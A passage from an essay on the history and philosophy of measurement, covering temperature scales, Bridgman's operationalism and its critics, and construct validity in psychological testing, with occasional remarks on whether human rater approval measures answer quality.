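where p is the pressure, v the volume, R a constant and T the absolute temperature. The small term φ is the gas's departure from the ideal, and the cooling experiments gave it as 0.001173 × (p/p₀) × (T₀/T)³, with p₀ for normal pressure and T₀ for the temperature of melting ice. To calculate φ they needed T, so they put in the uncorrected air-thermometer reading. They used the result to correct the thermometer, and could then calculate φ again from the corrected reading.

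At the boiling point of water, φ is about 0.00046. If the first reading is wrong by a tenth of a degree, φ changes by less than a thousandth of its value, and the corrected temperature is wrong by about a ten-thousandth of a degree. A second correction would shrink that error again, but Joule and Thomson stopped after one. Repeating the correction does not remove mistakes in the cooling measurements. Chang points out that physicists also had to show that the corrections keep getting smaller for every gas and that all gases give the same scale.

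Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. People start with an imperfect standard and use what they learn from it to replace it with a better one. He thinks an abstract concept such as absolute temperature has no values until somebody has successfully connected it to real instruments, so he doesn't think the corrected thermometers were closing in on numbers that already existed. A realist would disagree, but both can say why the new readings were better. Readings from different gases agreed more closely, and they fitted a theory that also explained the earlier disagreement.

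### International scales, 1927 to 1990

Gas thermometers remained too slow and difficult for everyday use, so in 1927 governments adopted an International Temperature Scale that laboratories could follow step by step. It assigned fixed temperatures to a few events, such as the boiling of water and the melting of gold, and specified the instruments and formulas to use in between (Fellmuth 2018, *Guide to the Realization of the ITS-90*). The scale had a small gap at 660°C, where laboratories switched from one instrument to another. Aluminium's freezing point fell in this gap, slightly above the first instrument's range and slightly below the second's, so it had no official value.

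Later scales changed the recipe and some of the numbers. The table gives temperatures in degrees Celsius.

| Scale | Silver freezes | Gold freezes | Water boils |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1927 | 960.5 | 1,063 | 100 |
| 1948 | 960.8 | 1,063 | 100 |
| 1968 | 961.93 | 1,064.43 | 100 |
| 1990 | 961.78 | 1,064.18 | 99.974 |

Between 1927 and 1990, the committees changed the temperature assigned to silver's freezing point, though silver itself had not changed. They wanted the scale to stay close to thermodynamic temperature, the quantity Thomson had defined, and they had better measurements of it.

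The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) treats the values assigned in a temperature scale as exact while the scale is in force, even if research reveals a bias, according to its *Mise en pratique for the definition of the kelvin in the SI* (2019). Each scale has its own quantity, written T₉₀ for the 1990 scale, and the bureau publishes the estimated difference between T₉₀ and the thermodynamic temperature T. BIPM's *Updated Estimates of the Differences between Thermodynamic Temperature T and the ITS-90* gives the difference at the freezing point of silver as 0.046 ± 0.014 degrees. NIST, the American standards institute, calls the 1990 scale an accepted "definition of temperature" but still describes thermodynamic temperature as the "true" one.

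This arrangement gives laboratories the convenience of an operational definition without committing them to operationalism, because they mean more by temperature than T₉₀. A company could similarly keep a rating procedure unchanged for several years and still admit that the procedure has errors, provided it kept a separate account of what good output is.

In *The International Temperature Scale of 1990 (ITS-90)* (1989), BIPM accepts that two thermometers approved for the scale may give detectably different values at the same temperature. According to Fellmuth, such differences can add half a thousandth of a degree or more to the uncertainty. BIPM treats the differences as uncertainty about a single quantity.

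### Why water boils at 99.98°C

As long as boiling water defined 100 degrees, nobody could have discovered that it boils at any other temperature.

In 1948 the General Conference on Weights and Measures (CGPM) accepted the principle of replacing the temperature scale's two fixed points with one, the triple point of water, where ice, liquid and vapor exist together. Laboratories could reproduce it more accurately than the melting point of ice. In 1954 the CGPM set its temperature at exactly 273.16 kelvins. Absolute zero and the triple point now fixed the size of a degree, so the boiling point of water had to be measured rather than defined. The practical scale of 1968 still set it at 100 °C.

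Leslie Guildner and Robert Edsinger measured temperature at the American National Bureau of Standards with a helium thermometer that worked on the same principle as Regnault's. Their main difficulty was keeping the bulb clean. Other gases cling to the metal walls and come off when the bulb gets hot, which raises the pressure and makes the bath seem hotter than it is. To remove these gases, they baked the bulb under vacuum at 750°C. Once, when they let damp helium into the space around the bulb, hydrogen passed through the platinum alloy and appeared inside within 20 seconds. After that, they surrounded the bulb with argon during the baking to keep hydrogen out.

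Guildner and Edsinger (1976) found in *Deviation of International Practical Temperatures from Thermodynamic Temperatures* that water boils 0.0252 of a degree below 100°C, at about 99.975°C. They attributed most earlier, higher results to gas on the thermometer's walls. Physics Today's *New values for boiling and freezing points* (1976) reported that their work might lead to a new international scale. On the international scale of 1990, which dropped boiling water as a fixed point, water boils at 99.974°C.

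This figure was not quite right either. BIPM's current estimate is that the thermodynamic temperature is 0.00974 of a degree higher than the 1990 scale shows:

373.124 + 0.00974 = 373.134 kelvins

Subtracting 273.15 gives 99.984°C. Guildner and Edsinger's value was therefore about 0.009°C too low, roughly four times the uncertainty they stated. The 1990 scale still gives 99.974°C, because its values stay fixed until a new scale replaces it.

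An operationalist could reply that the conference changed the meaning of "degree" rather than correcting an error, and that the boiling point was 100 under the old meaning. This is true of the number 100, which depends on how the scale is defined. If the conference had set the triple point at about 273.20 and moved the Celsius zero to match, water would still boil at 100.00. It chose 273.16 to fit the best measurements of its time, which were slightly off.

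The measured ratio between two fixed temperatures also changed. The absolute temperature of boiling water is about 1.366 times that of the triple point, whatever size of degree people choose. Earlier experimenters had got this ratio slightly wrong because of gas on the walls of their bulbs, and choosing a different degree would not have removed that error.

### The kelvin since 2019

In 2019 a new definition of the kelvin replaced the one based on the triple point of water. It fixes the Boltzmann constant, which converts temperature into energy, at exactly 1.380649 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. One kelvin is the change in temperature that changes thermal energy by that many joules. The committee chose the value to keep the best estimate of the triple point at 273.16 kelvins. That figure had been exact by definition since 1954, but it now has an uncertainty of 0.0001 kelvins.

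The definition names no instrument. According to BIPM, a laboratory may use any method that gets from the fixed constants to a temperature. One method measures the speed of sound in a gas. For a gas of single atoms with mass m, the speed u and the temperature are related by

T = 3mu² / 5k

where k is the Boltzmann constant. Sound travels through argon at about 308 metres per second at the triple point of water. Another method measures the faint electrical noise that heat produces in a resistor, which involves no gas at all.

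The bureau recommends a method only after at least two independent teams have carried it out with the necessary accuracy and the results have been compared with those of methods it already accepts. Wedgwood's critics relied on the same kind of agreement between results, but they knew far less about the size of their own errors. The bureau also requires a full account of a method's uncertainties, which shows users how much disagreement to expect.

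## Bridgman's operationalism and its critics, 1927 to 1966

Physicists treat temperatures measured by quite different methods as values of one quantity. Percy Bridgman argued in 1927 that, strictly speaking, two methods define two concepts, even when their numbers agree. He came to this view partly through his own laboratory work, where, like Wedgwood, he could produce conditions that no existing instrument could measure.

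### Pressures beyond every gauge

Bridgman, a Harvard physicist, won the Nobel Prize in 1946 for his work on materials under very high pressure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he reached pressures nearly a hundred times higher than anyone before him, and every gauge known at the time failed at those levels. Each time he broke his own record, he needed a new way to measure the pressure.

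*Percy Williams Bridgman* (Kemble and Birch, 1970), a memoir for the National Academy of Sciences, describes how Bridgman built his pressure scale. His primary standard was a free-piston gauge, in which the compressed fluid pushes against a small loaded piston, and the pressure is the load divided by the piston's area. For everyday use he preferred a coil of manganin wire, an alloy whose electrical resistance rises with pressure, because the coil could sit inside a sealed system. An earlier researcher had found that the resistance rises linearly with pressure up to 4,200 atmospheres. In 1911 Bridgman compared the coil with his piston gauge and found that the relationship stayed linear to at least 12,000 kilograms per square centimetre, or about 11,600 atmospheres.

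Like thermometer makers, he also used a fixed point, the pressure at which mercury melts at 0°C, which he put at 7,640 kilograms per square centimetre. All his compressibility measurements with the manganin gauge depended directly on this figure. In 1963, two years after his death, researchers with much more elaborate apparatus got 7,715.6, about 1 percent higher.

Bridgman did most of this work with his own hands. He drilled holes 17 inches long and a sixteenth of an inch wide through solid steel, and each hole took seven or eight hours. In less than two months of 1910, at least five parts of his apparatus exploded. Kemble and Birch suspect that his word "operational" originally had a lot to do with this kind of labor.

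### Lightning at both ends of a train

In 1914, after a colleague died, Bridgman had to teach two advanced courses in electrodynamics. He later recalled that the obscurity of the subject's basic ideas had greatly distressed him. The courses also gave him his first real encounter with Albert Einstein's 1905 special theory of relativity.

Isaac Newton declined to define time because, he said, everyone knew what it was, and he added that true time flows evenly whatever else happens. If so, whether two events are simultaneous doesn't depend on who is watching. Einstein noticed that judging simultaneity for distant events takes a different procedure from judging it for events in one place. He proposed sending light from each event to the point midway between them. The events are simultaneous if the light from both arrives together.

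Suppose lightning strikes both ends of a moving train and leaves marks on the train and the track. A woman standing beside the track, halfway between the marks on it, sees both flashes at once and concludes that the strikes were simultaneous. A passenger in the middle of the train is moving toward the light from the front, so he sees that flash first. He is also halfway between the marks on the train, and for him too light travels equally fast in both directions, so by the same procedure he concludes, just as correctly, that the front strike came first.

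In *The Logic of Modern Physics*, Bridgman (1927) drew a general lesson from Einstein's work on simultaneity, though he admitted that Einstein had never stated it. Bridgman argued that physicists could have been ready for Einstein's result before any experiment on fast-moving bodies if they had asked what they do when they judge two events to be simultaneous. He wanted them to examine all their concepts this way, to "render unnecessary the services of the unborn Einsteins".

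In *Operationism again*, a paper on how psychologists read Bridgman, Green thinks this ambition was the real mistake. He argues that scientists need concepts whose meaning is partly open, because otherwise they decide in advance how the world works instead of finding out. Bridgman came to a similar view, and in 1959 he found it "incomprehensible" that he had once expected to rule out any bright new idea against which he would be defenseless.

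### One word for several lengths

Bridgman stated the doctrine in one sentence of his 1927 book: "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". The operations are physical for a physical concept such as length, and mental for a mathematical one such as continuity. On this view, a concept with no operations has no meaning. Bridgman therefore called Newton's absolute time meaningless, rather than nonexistent, since every way of measuring time is relative.

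He treated many questions in the same way. He thought it meaningless to ask whether everything in the solar system, rulers included, is changing size at the same rate, because no measurement could show it. He wrote that asking whether a star is at rest is meaningless too. Norton (2022), in *Logical Positivism and Logical Empiricism*, points out that the star example no longer works, since astronomers can measure a star's motion against the faint radiation that fills the universe. Bridgman could answer that this is still motion relative to something, but he could not have given the question that meaning in 1927.

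Length was Bridgman's main example. To measure a house, someone lays a rod along it, marks where the rod ends, moves the rod forward to the mark and counts how many times the rod fits. The rod has to be at its standard temperature, and a rod held upright needs a correction because its own weight distorts it.

A moving streetcar is harder. One method is to climb aboard with the rod and proceed as before. Einstein's method, which also works for things nobody can board, is to station people with synchronized clocks along the route. The two who find themselves level with the front and back of the car at an agreed moment then measure the distance between them. The two methods agree when the car is standing still, but not when it moves. If L₀ is the length that the rod gives aboard the car, v the car's speed and c the speed of light, Einstein's method gives

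L = L₀ √(1 − v²/c²)

A car that measures 10 metres from the inside would measure 8 metres by the clocks if it passed at six-tenths of the speed of light. At the speed of a real streetcar, the difference is far too small to detect. Bridgman concluded that Einstein's "length" does not mean the same as ours.

He said the same about methods whose results do agree. Surveyors measure one base line with a tape and then calculate the other distances from the angles between lines of sight. This assumes that light travels in straight lines and that Euclid's geometry holds for it. Bridgman called the first kind of length tactual and the second optical. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes measuring a distance like that to the moon by timing light on its way there and back. If light travelling at speed c takes t seconds for the round trip, the distance is ct/2, so a trip of 2.56 seconds gives about 384,000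 kilometres. Nobody can lay rods along that route to compare. Even light signals are useless for remote stars, so astronomers rely on rough connections between a star's brightness and its spectrum. Bridgman thought that saying a star is 100,000 light years away is a different kind of statement from saying that a goalpost is 100 metres away.

Strictly, each of these lengths should have its own name. Bridgman allowed physicists to keep one name if the methods gave the same numbers, within experimental error, wherever both could be used. He regarded this as a convenience and warned that better measurements might show a difference.

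Very small lengths posed a worse problem. Physicists calculated the diameter of an electron by putting measurements into the equations of electrodynamics, but nobody knew whether those equations held at such a small scale. Testing them required independent measurements of length, and the only lengths physicists had at that scale came from the equations. This is the coordination problem again, with no second instrument available. Similarly, anyone who can identify good answers only by asking raters cannot test the claim that raters prefer good answers.

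### A definition that cannot measure badly

In a 1928 review of Bridgman's book, the philosopher L. J. Russell anticipated Gillies's 1972 point that a procedure which defines a concept is automatically valid. According to Schlesinger's (1967) encyclopedia article on operationalism, Russell observed that scientists often call one operation better than another, which can only mean that it better captures something beyond both operations.

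Bridgman's own mercury point is an example of this. Anyone who says that 7,715.6 is a better value than 7,640 is saying that mercury melts at a particular pressure and that the later researchers came closer to it.

An operationalist can explain some errors without giving up the doctrine. If dirt separates two gauge blocks, or a piston sticks, the experimenter has not carried out the procedure that defines the quantity, so the result doesn't count. On this account, the mercury figure was wrong because Bridgman performed the right operations imperfectly. But this explanation doesn't cover cases where people follow the instructions exactly and the result still misleads them, as when a rater reads both answers, follows every rule and misses the planted error.

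Bridgman gave a better answer in his later writings, though it gives up his original claim. In 1938 he admitted that calling a concept synonymous with its operations was "obviously going too far when taken out of context". He now wrote that to know what he meant by a term, he must know the conditions under which he would use it. People use a word like "length" when they measure, but also when they cut cloth or ask whether a sofa will go through a door. A method of measuring length that gave useless results in those cases would be a bad one. The Stanford Encyclopedia concludes that validity becomes a real question again, because a method can fit the rest of a concept's meaning well or badly.

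In his 1927 book, Bridgman had already remarked that a term's true meaning is found in what people do with it, not what they say about it. The same test can be applied to "good answer". People use the phrase when an answer pleases them, but also when the program it contains runs or a doctor confirms the advice, and they take it back when they discover a mistake. An accurate list of the operations behind the phrase would therefore include much more than rating.

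### Two rulers, two concepts

Russell had another objection, which Green considers decisive. If ruler-length and survey-length are different concepts because the procedures differ, then so are lengths measured with two different rulers, or by one person with the same ruler on Monday and on Tuesday. In *Philosophy of Natural Science* (1966), the philosopher of science Carl Hempel turned a similar complaint into the best-known argument against operationalism. He thought that strict operationalists would need a new concept of length or temperature for every variation in method, and that the list would be "theoretically endless". These concepts would be unconnected, whereas scientists want to explain a great deal with a few connected ones.

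Bridgman had answered part of this in advance. He held that physicists should treat any detail of a procedure as possibly important until experiments show otherwise. Nobody specifies the exact path along which to move a measuring rod, because experience has shown that the path makes no difference. He also asked whether it matters if someone boards the moving streetcar from the front or from behind, and concluded that it apparently doesn't. The same reply applies to measurements made on Monday and on Tuesday. According to Norton, some of Bridgman's remarks from 1938 can be read as anticipating Hempel's objection. In them, Bridgman grants that the concepts multiply, but insists that it is never "safe" to assume that different operations agree.

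So the two men disagreed about what physicists may assume at the start. Hempel started from one concept and asked how various methods could measure it, while Bridgman wanted evidence that the methods had anything in common. Bridgman's starting point seems safer, because Regnault would never have found out that mercury thermometers disagree if he had taken their agreement for granted.

Bridgman's view of methods that agree is harder to defend. Two rulers give the same number for every table and doorway, and the obvious explanation is that each object has one length, which both rulers measure. Green argues that without a shared quantity, agreement between methods would mean no more than a thermometer in someone's mouth and a tape measure around their belly both reading 37. That match is a coincidence, which nobody would expect to happen again with the next person.

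Bridgman's own results are a much better example of agreement. He measured how far solids shrink under pressures of up to 100,000 kilograms per square centimetre. Kemble and Birch report that later researchers repeated many of these measurements with shock waves, a completely independent technique, and got results that agreed remarkably well with his. Under Bridgman's rule, physicists may therefore use one word for both quantities, but the rule doesn't explain why the numbers keep matching.

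One way to limit the number of concepts is to choose a single procedure as the definition and treat all the others as indirect measurements. Schlesinger considers this for length, which a clock can measure because a pendulum that takes two seconds to swing out and back is about a metre long. We could say that a measuring rod defines length and that the clock only measures it indirectly, through a law about pendulums. But Schlesinger finds this much harder to defend for temperature. A mercury thermometer relies on the theory that bodies expand with heat, a platinum thermometer relies on the theory that electrical resistance changes with heat, and there is no better reason to choose one as the definition than the other. He concludes that each procedure gives only part of the concept's meaning.

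### Readings that theory corrects

Hempel also argued that scientists must be free to revise their measuring procedures as their theories improve. *Operationism*, a set of course notes on his book, lists among his objections that laws and theories sometimes show a procedure to be only approximately right. Operationalism rules this out because it defines a concept by its measuring procedure, so there is no separate quantity for the procedure to approximate.

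The history of the air thermometer supports Hempel. Joule and Thomson's absolute scale differed measurably from Regnault's air thermometer at temperatures where both could be used. Under Bridgman's rule for keeping a name, physicists should probably have given the new quantity a different name. Instead, they called it temperature and said the air thermometer had been slightly wrong.

Bridgman could reply that they had changed concepts and were free to do so, but he would then need a reason to think the change was an improvement. Hempel's reason was that a concept's value depends on the laws that connect it with other concepts. He pictured science as a net in which the concepts are knots and the laws are the threads between them. A water thermometer defines a temperature scale by a clear procedure, but hardly any simple law mentions that scale, whereas absolute temperature appears in the laws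 of gases, sound and engines. A clear procedure is therefore not enough to make a concept worth having, and theory helps determine which procedures scientists keep.

Bridgman could partly justify a choice of operations by its convenience, and he noted that Einstein had chosen his partly because they made the mathematics simple. But a scale that is convenient because it fits a dozen independent laws has more in its favor than one that merely saves time.

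### Concepts that no instrument reads directly

Einstein did not accept the lesson that Bridgman had taken from his work. Einstein's general theory of relativity explains gravity by the curvature of space-time, and in 1927 Bridgman doubted that this idea was close enough to physical experience. In a 1949 volume of essays on Einstein, Bridgman went further, accusing him of returning to the uncritical attitude that the special theory had exposed. Einstein replied briefly that a theory does not need each of its statements to be separately testable by some operation.

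Bridgman had less to object to here than it seems, because he himself accepted several concepts that can't be measured directly. One was the stress inside a solid body, the force that each part exerts on its neighbors. A gauge in the middle of a steel beam would disturb the stress it was meant to measure, so engineers calculate the stress from what happens outside the beam. Another was the wave function of quantum mechanics. Bridgman eventually said that theorists could invent whatever they liked, as long as the theory as a whole connected to operations somewhere. The physicist R. B. Lindsay pointed out in 1953 that this was also Einstein's position.

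The 1927 book also draws a more useful distinction, between concepts that people can reach only through the operations that define them and concepts they can also reach in other, physically different ways. Bridgman put mechanical stress in the second group and was willing to call it real. He put the electric field in the first, because he could find no evidence for it apart from the charges and forces that physicists use to define it. The test is sensible whether or not he was right about the field, but it fits poorly with his claim that each procedure makes its own concept. An answer's factual accuracy passes the test, since people can check it in two different ways, with a reference book or a panel of raters. It is less clear what besides readers' reactions could establish that an answer is charming.

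Schlesinger reports the complaint that operationalism, once softened in this way, is a platitude, because even before Bridgman nobody would have wanted a theory with no bearing on anything observable. Schlesinger replies that the outlook still affects what scientists expect. People who think of force as mass times acceleration, and not as something hidden behind it, will assume that electromagnetic forces obey Newton's laws as soon as they see charged bodies accelerate, although those forces have a quite different origin. But this is jumping to conclusions, which Bridgman had hoped to prevent.

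### Pencil-and-paper operations

Bridgman never said precisely what an operation is. Measuring a room with a rod involves counting, which is mental, and most measurements in physics also involve calculation. He called such steps "paper-and-pencil" operations and complained in 1938 that people wrongly thought he allowed only physical ones.

At a symposium on operationalism in 1953, the physicist Henry Margenau turned this into a dilemma. If operations include thinking and writing, every concept has them, even those of theology, and the doctrine excludes nothing. If only laboratory procedures count, the doctrine excludes much of physics, including mathematical continuity, which was one of Bridgman's first examples. Between any two points on a continuous line there is a third. We can convince ourselves of this by repeatedly averaging numbers, but no instrument can keep dividing a line forever.

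Bridgman answered, most fully in 1959, that mental operations are legitimate intermediate steps as long as they eventually lead back to instruments. For example, a physicist may measure the strengths E and H of an electric and a magnetic field, calculate the energy per unit volume on paper as (E² + H²)/8π, and use the result to predict something another instrument can check. This answer avoids triviality, at least for clear cases, because it still excludes Newton's absolute time, from which no calculation leads to a measurement.

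It doesn't say how long the chain may be, or how much a calculation may add along the way. Norton observes that mental operations are creative enough to produce the many universes of modern cosmology, and it is hard to say whether those ever lead back to an instrument. Bridgman conceded at the symposium that he had not really analysed what makes an operation suitable. He also disowned the name others had given his view, saying that he had "created a Frankenstein, which has certainly got away from me", and that he hated the word "operationalism" because it suggested a dogma. He meant a habit of describing science in terms of what people do.

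### "As private as my toothache"

Many people who took up operationalism liked it because operations are public. The logical positivists, philosophers who held that a statement has meaning only if experience could verify it, wanted science to rest on reports that anyone could check. One of them, Otto Neurath, thought that even his own observations should be recorded in the third person, for example as a report that Otto saw a table at a stated time. Behaviorist psychologists hoped that operations would free them from relying on what people said about their inner lives. According to the course notes on Hempel, the usual conditions are that any competent observer must be able to carry out the operation and that its result must not depend on who does so.

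In a talk to a congress at Harvard in 1939, Bridgman said that science consists of continually checking that one is doing what one means to do, and that nobody can do this checking for anyone else. He called it "as private as my toothache". He regarded someone else's report of an operation as a different kind of thing from an operation he had performed himself.

This fits a man who made his own apparatus and rarely published with anyone else, and it has some merit, since scientists who read that a colleague has measured a pressure still have to judge whether to believe it. But if only my own operations give my words their meaning, then your "length" and mine are different concepts, and Russell's objection becomes hardest to answer. Operational definitions would also lose their main practical attraction, that a stranger can follow the instructions and get the same number. A company that defined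 good output by its raters' recorded clicks could quote Bridgman's famous sentence in support, but its definition would consist entirely of other people's reports.

### Duty, justice and free will

Bridgman expected his method to change ethics as well as physics. He wrote in 1927 that anyone who examined a popular discussion of moral or religious questions in operational terms would see how much reform was needed. He thought the question of free will was meaningless. Someone who takes the left fork in a road may feel that they could have taken the right fork, but Bridgman challenged anyone to name an objective test that could prove it afterwards.

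In *The Intelligent Individual and Society* (1938), Bridgman examined duty, responsibility, right and justice. *Halting Progress* (Gotesky, 1938), a hostile review in a Marxist journal, reports his conclusions. Bridgman held that duty has no spiritual authority behind it, and that people apply the word confusedly to actions they believe will benefit themselves or others. He held that morality is social and keeps changing, and that the state's authority comes from the superior force of a group of well-placed men. He also concluded that the life of intelligence is better than any other, and that society should serve the individual rather than the reverse.

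Gotesky objected that Bridgman had reached these views by examining his own attitudes, when a true operationalist would have studied society. He also applied the operational method to Bridgman's own principle that society must serve each individual. He argued that the principle was "operationally meaningless" because nobody could carry it out, since everyone else would have to give up their interests for mine and I would have to give up mine for theirs.

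That is a little unfair, since Bridgman may only have meant that governments should leave people alone. But Gotesky had found a real difficulty. Bridgman's treatment of duty describes how people use the word and offers nothing like a measuring rod. If the lack of a measurement counts against absolute duty, it should count equally against the claim that an intelligent life is the best one. Kemble and Birch say that Bridgman tended to treat intellectual honesty as the supreme ethical problem facing mankind, and he never seems to have thought that this conviction needed a measurement to support it.

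### Carrying a word into new territory

Few philosophers after Hempel defended the claim that a concept is nothing more than its operations. Scientists still look for operational definitions when a concept seems vague, and Norton still finds strict operational thinking in one area of philosophy, the theory of personal probability. In that theory, a statement that someone is 70 percent sure of rain is a statement about which bets they would accept.

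Bridgman's warning about extending concepts has lasted better. He pointed out that a concept's procedures work only within some range, but people can keep using the word and the mathematics outside it. An equation of motion looks the same whether it describes a star or an electron, and the number line has no mark where measurement stops. "Our verbal machinery has no built-in cutoff," he wrote in 1959. In 1927 he had said that concepts are meaningless in regions that no experiment has reached. That was too strong by the standard he adopted later, but he also made the more moderate point that people will inevitably talk about such regions and should know that they are extrapolating.

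Chang, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, considers the problem of extending concepts one of Bridgman's key early motives, and he uses it to answer Hempel. He reads operations as the safest way to extend a concept, because each new procedure gives people something definite to compare with the old ones. Everyday knowledge can also link the two regions, since Wedgwood's critics relied on what anyone who melted silver already knew.

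The warning applies to rater approval even if one rejects the rest of Bridgman's views. Suppose raters do well at choosing between two short answers on subjects they know. A developer might then ask them to choose between two long technical reports that they can't follow. The instructions and buttons would be the same, and the developer would still record the results as "preferred answer". Bridgman would ask what the raters are now doing when they choose, and whether anyone has compared their choices with another method on reports that somebody can check.

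## Defining mental qualities by tests and choices, 1920s to today

A rater's click is more like an answer on an intelligence test than the height of a mercury column, because the click and the answer are both a person's response to a question. Psychologists were already defining mental qualities by answers to tests before Bridgman's book came out. By the 1950s, some of them had worked out how to criticize a test of a quality that nobody can observe directly. Meanwhile, economists had begun to define people's preferences by their choices.

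### A nation of fourteen-year-olds

During the First World War, American army psychologists gave intelligence tests to recruits and concluded that the average adult had a "mental age" of about fourteen. The figure alarmed the public. In *The Mystery Of The "A" Men*, the journalist Walter Lippmann (1922) warned that numerical scores make it easy to mistake an intelligence test for something like a ruler. He wrote that people know how to isolate length, whether in an army of soldiers or a heap of bricks.

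In 1923, the psychologist Edwin Boring replied to doubts about intelligence tests in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*, writing that "Intelligence is what the tests test." He called this definition narrow and offered it as a starting point "until further scientific observation allows us to extend the definition". On that basis, psychologists could already say that people who repeat a test get much the same score, that different tests rank people in roughly the same order, and that children improve until their teens while mostly keeping their rank.

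Boring blamed the alarm on vocabulary. Psychologists had called a test score a "mental age", so people took it to describe the whole mind, including skills and knowledge that keep growing in adulthood. Some competent army surgeons had scored badly, but Boring thought this suggested only that they had taken longer to become competent. He wished psychologists had picked a more technical word than "intelligence". People are unlikely to confuse Brinell hardness with hardness in general, but they still tend to read "intelligence" or "good" in its ordinary sense after someone has redefined it.

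Boring proposed to extend the definition with correlations. A correlation is 0 when two sets of scores have no straight-line relation and 1 when they rise together in a perfect straight line. He took a correlation of 60 percent between a skill and an intelligence test to mean that the skill was 60 percent intelligence and 40 percent something else. Psychologists now square the figure, so a correlation of 0.6 means the two sets of scores share 36 percent of their variation.

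### Stevens's revolution and Tolman's rats

Boring's student Stanley Smith Stevens turned this modest starting point into a program. In 1935 he argued that psychologists must define every concept by public, repeatable operations, and he promised a revolution that would end the possibility of revolutions. In *Psychological operationisms at Harvard*, Verhaegh examined Boring's comments on the drafts and found that this phrase, along with others among the strongest in Stevens's paper, came from Boring.

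Stevens said that every operation comes down to discrimination, or telling things apart. Douglas McGregor, another of Boring's students, gave the example of measuring a ten-centimetre object. The observer lays it against a scale and sees no difference between its length and ten centimetres on the scale. Someone who listens to two tones and reports whether they differ is making the same kind of judgment. A psychologist can therefore study hearing by recording which tones people can distinguish, without asking what the tones are like to hear.

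One reason for this caution was a formula known as Fechner's law, which psychologists used to calculate how strong a sensation is:

γ = k log(β/b)

Here β is the size of the stimulus, such as the brightness of a lamp, b is the faintest stimulus a person can detect, and k is a constant. In 1930 the psychologist H. M. Johnson objected that γ is only a number calculated from the other three. Anyone claiming that γ equals the intensity of a sensation would need a separate way to measure the sensation. This is the same coordination problem that arises in thermometry when measuring temperature.

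Tolman used the time since the last feeding only as a stand-in for the feeling of hunger, though this measure seems to avoid the problem. Feest argues that Stevens did not mean to reduce mental states to procedures either. On her reading, he believed that an experimenter could study an experience only through what the subject could tell apart, not that having the experience is the same as telling two tones apart. The definition was a way to start an investigation, which might show that the definition needed changing.

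Feest's *Operationism in Psychology* extends this account to later research. In an interview with Sutton (2025), *Scientific research, in my mind, is still a human activity at heart*, she gives the example of implicit memory. Researchers first identified it through priming tests, in which people may recognise a word faster because they saw it earlier, even if they don't remember seeing it. The tests gave researchers something to study before they knew what implicit memory was.

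Feest's reading makes good sense of the experiments, but Verhaegh concludes that the Harvard psychologists mostly used operationalism to justify what they were already doing and to attack rival schools. Bridgman, whose authority they invoked, wrote privately in 1936 that he had "rather washed my hands" of Stevens. *Of Immortal Mythological Beasts* (Green, 1992) describes how undergraduates still learned to define a variable such as anger by an outward sign, for example loudness of voice or blood pressure.

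### What else should an anxious person do?

In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), the American psychologists Cronbach and Meehl asked how to judge a test when no other measure deserves to be the standard. They explained that a researcher interested in hunger as a bodily need would not accept time since feeding as its equivalent, because hunger in that sense also depends on energy expenditure. A rat that has run in a wheel for six hours has probably used more energy than one that slept, though both would count as equally hungry if hunger were measured by time alone.

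Psychologists had usually judged a test by how well it predicted some accepted criterion, such as a psychiatrist's opinion. For a test of compulsive rigidity, a psychiatrist might rate a patient as rigid for leaning over to straighten a desk blotter. Cronbach and Meehl saw no reason to trust that sign more than the test, and they noted that "compulsive rigidity" does not mean "social stimulus value to psychiatrists", or the impression a patient makes on them.

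They proposed judging the test by its construct validity. A construct is a quality that researchers suppose people have and expect to affect test performance. Its meaning comes from a network of expected relations: what people with more of the quality should do, and which other qualities should or should not go with it. Researchers use the network to predict how test scores will relate to other observations, and then check those predictions.

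Cronbach and Meehl work through an invented test, X. Its scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. X might measure anxiety, but it might also measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would hate to fail. X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.55 with how badly painful electric shocks disrupt a person's thinking. Patients diagnosed with anxiety score higher than people without a diagnosis. X has almost no correlation with career aims or social class, which counts against ambition. No single result is conclusive, but together they fit anxiety much better than ambition.

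A high correlation can also count against a test. Churchgoers should score higher than other people on a test of attitudes to the church, but if the scores matched attendance almost perfectly, the test would probably be measuring attendance rather than attitudes. An intelligence test is a poor measure of how well pupils think if coaching raises their scores without improving their schoolwork.

Because of the network, people can also come to trust a test more than the standard they first used to judge it. Cronbach and Meehl compare this to the thermometer, which people accepted because it roughly agreed with their sense of touch and later trusted more than touch. People likewise first accepted Alfred Binet's intelligence test because it agreed with teachers' opinions. By 1955, if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers called the child stupid, psychologists would look for what had misled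 the teachers or held back the child's schoolwork. Chang's epistemic iteration describes the same process. The case for trusting the thermometer over its original standard is stronger, though, because it gave steadier melting points than touch could and its readings fitted the gas laws, whereas psychologists had no comparable laws for intelligence.

A failed prediction doesn't show whether the test fails to measure anxiety, the theory of anxiety is wrong, or someone ran the experiment badly. Duhem had found the same difficulty in physics. Researchers can then easily protect a favorite test by changing the theory, so Cronbach and Meehl required fresh data after any such change. They also admitted that people must accept the same theoretical network before they can agree on a test's validity. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" for open assault and another includes hidden hostility, the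 same evidence may convince only one of them.

### Courtesy, honesty and the halo

In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike noticed that ratings of teachers' intelligence correlated at 0.63 with ratings of their voices. He thought this was far too high to reflect the teachers themselves. Raters who like someone tend to score that person well on everything, a tendency psychologists call the halo effect.

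Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, designed a table to expose such effects. It lists the correlations among several traits, each measured by several methods. Two measures of the same trait should agree substantially even when the methods differ. They should also agree better than measures of different traits do, even those that share a method. The traits should correlate with one another in the same pattern under every method.

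Few studies met these conditions. In data from 1934, schoolchildren rated each other's courtesy, honesty, poise and drive at school, and also took a word-association test meant to measure the same traits. Ratings of different traits correlated between 0.63 and 0.78, but ratings and test scores for the same trait correlated between 0.10 and 0.16. A child's courtesy rating was therefore a much better guide to the child's honesty rating than to the child's courtesy score on the test.

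The word-association test and the ratings correlated at only 0.13 for courtesy, partly because the test was unreliable. Its reliability was 0.28, compared with 0.82 for the ratings. By the usual formula, two measures with these reliabilities would still be expected to correlate at √(0.28 × 0.82), or about 0.48, if they measured exactly the same trait, which is well above the actual figure.

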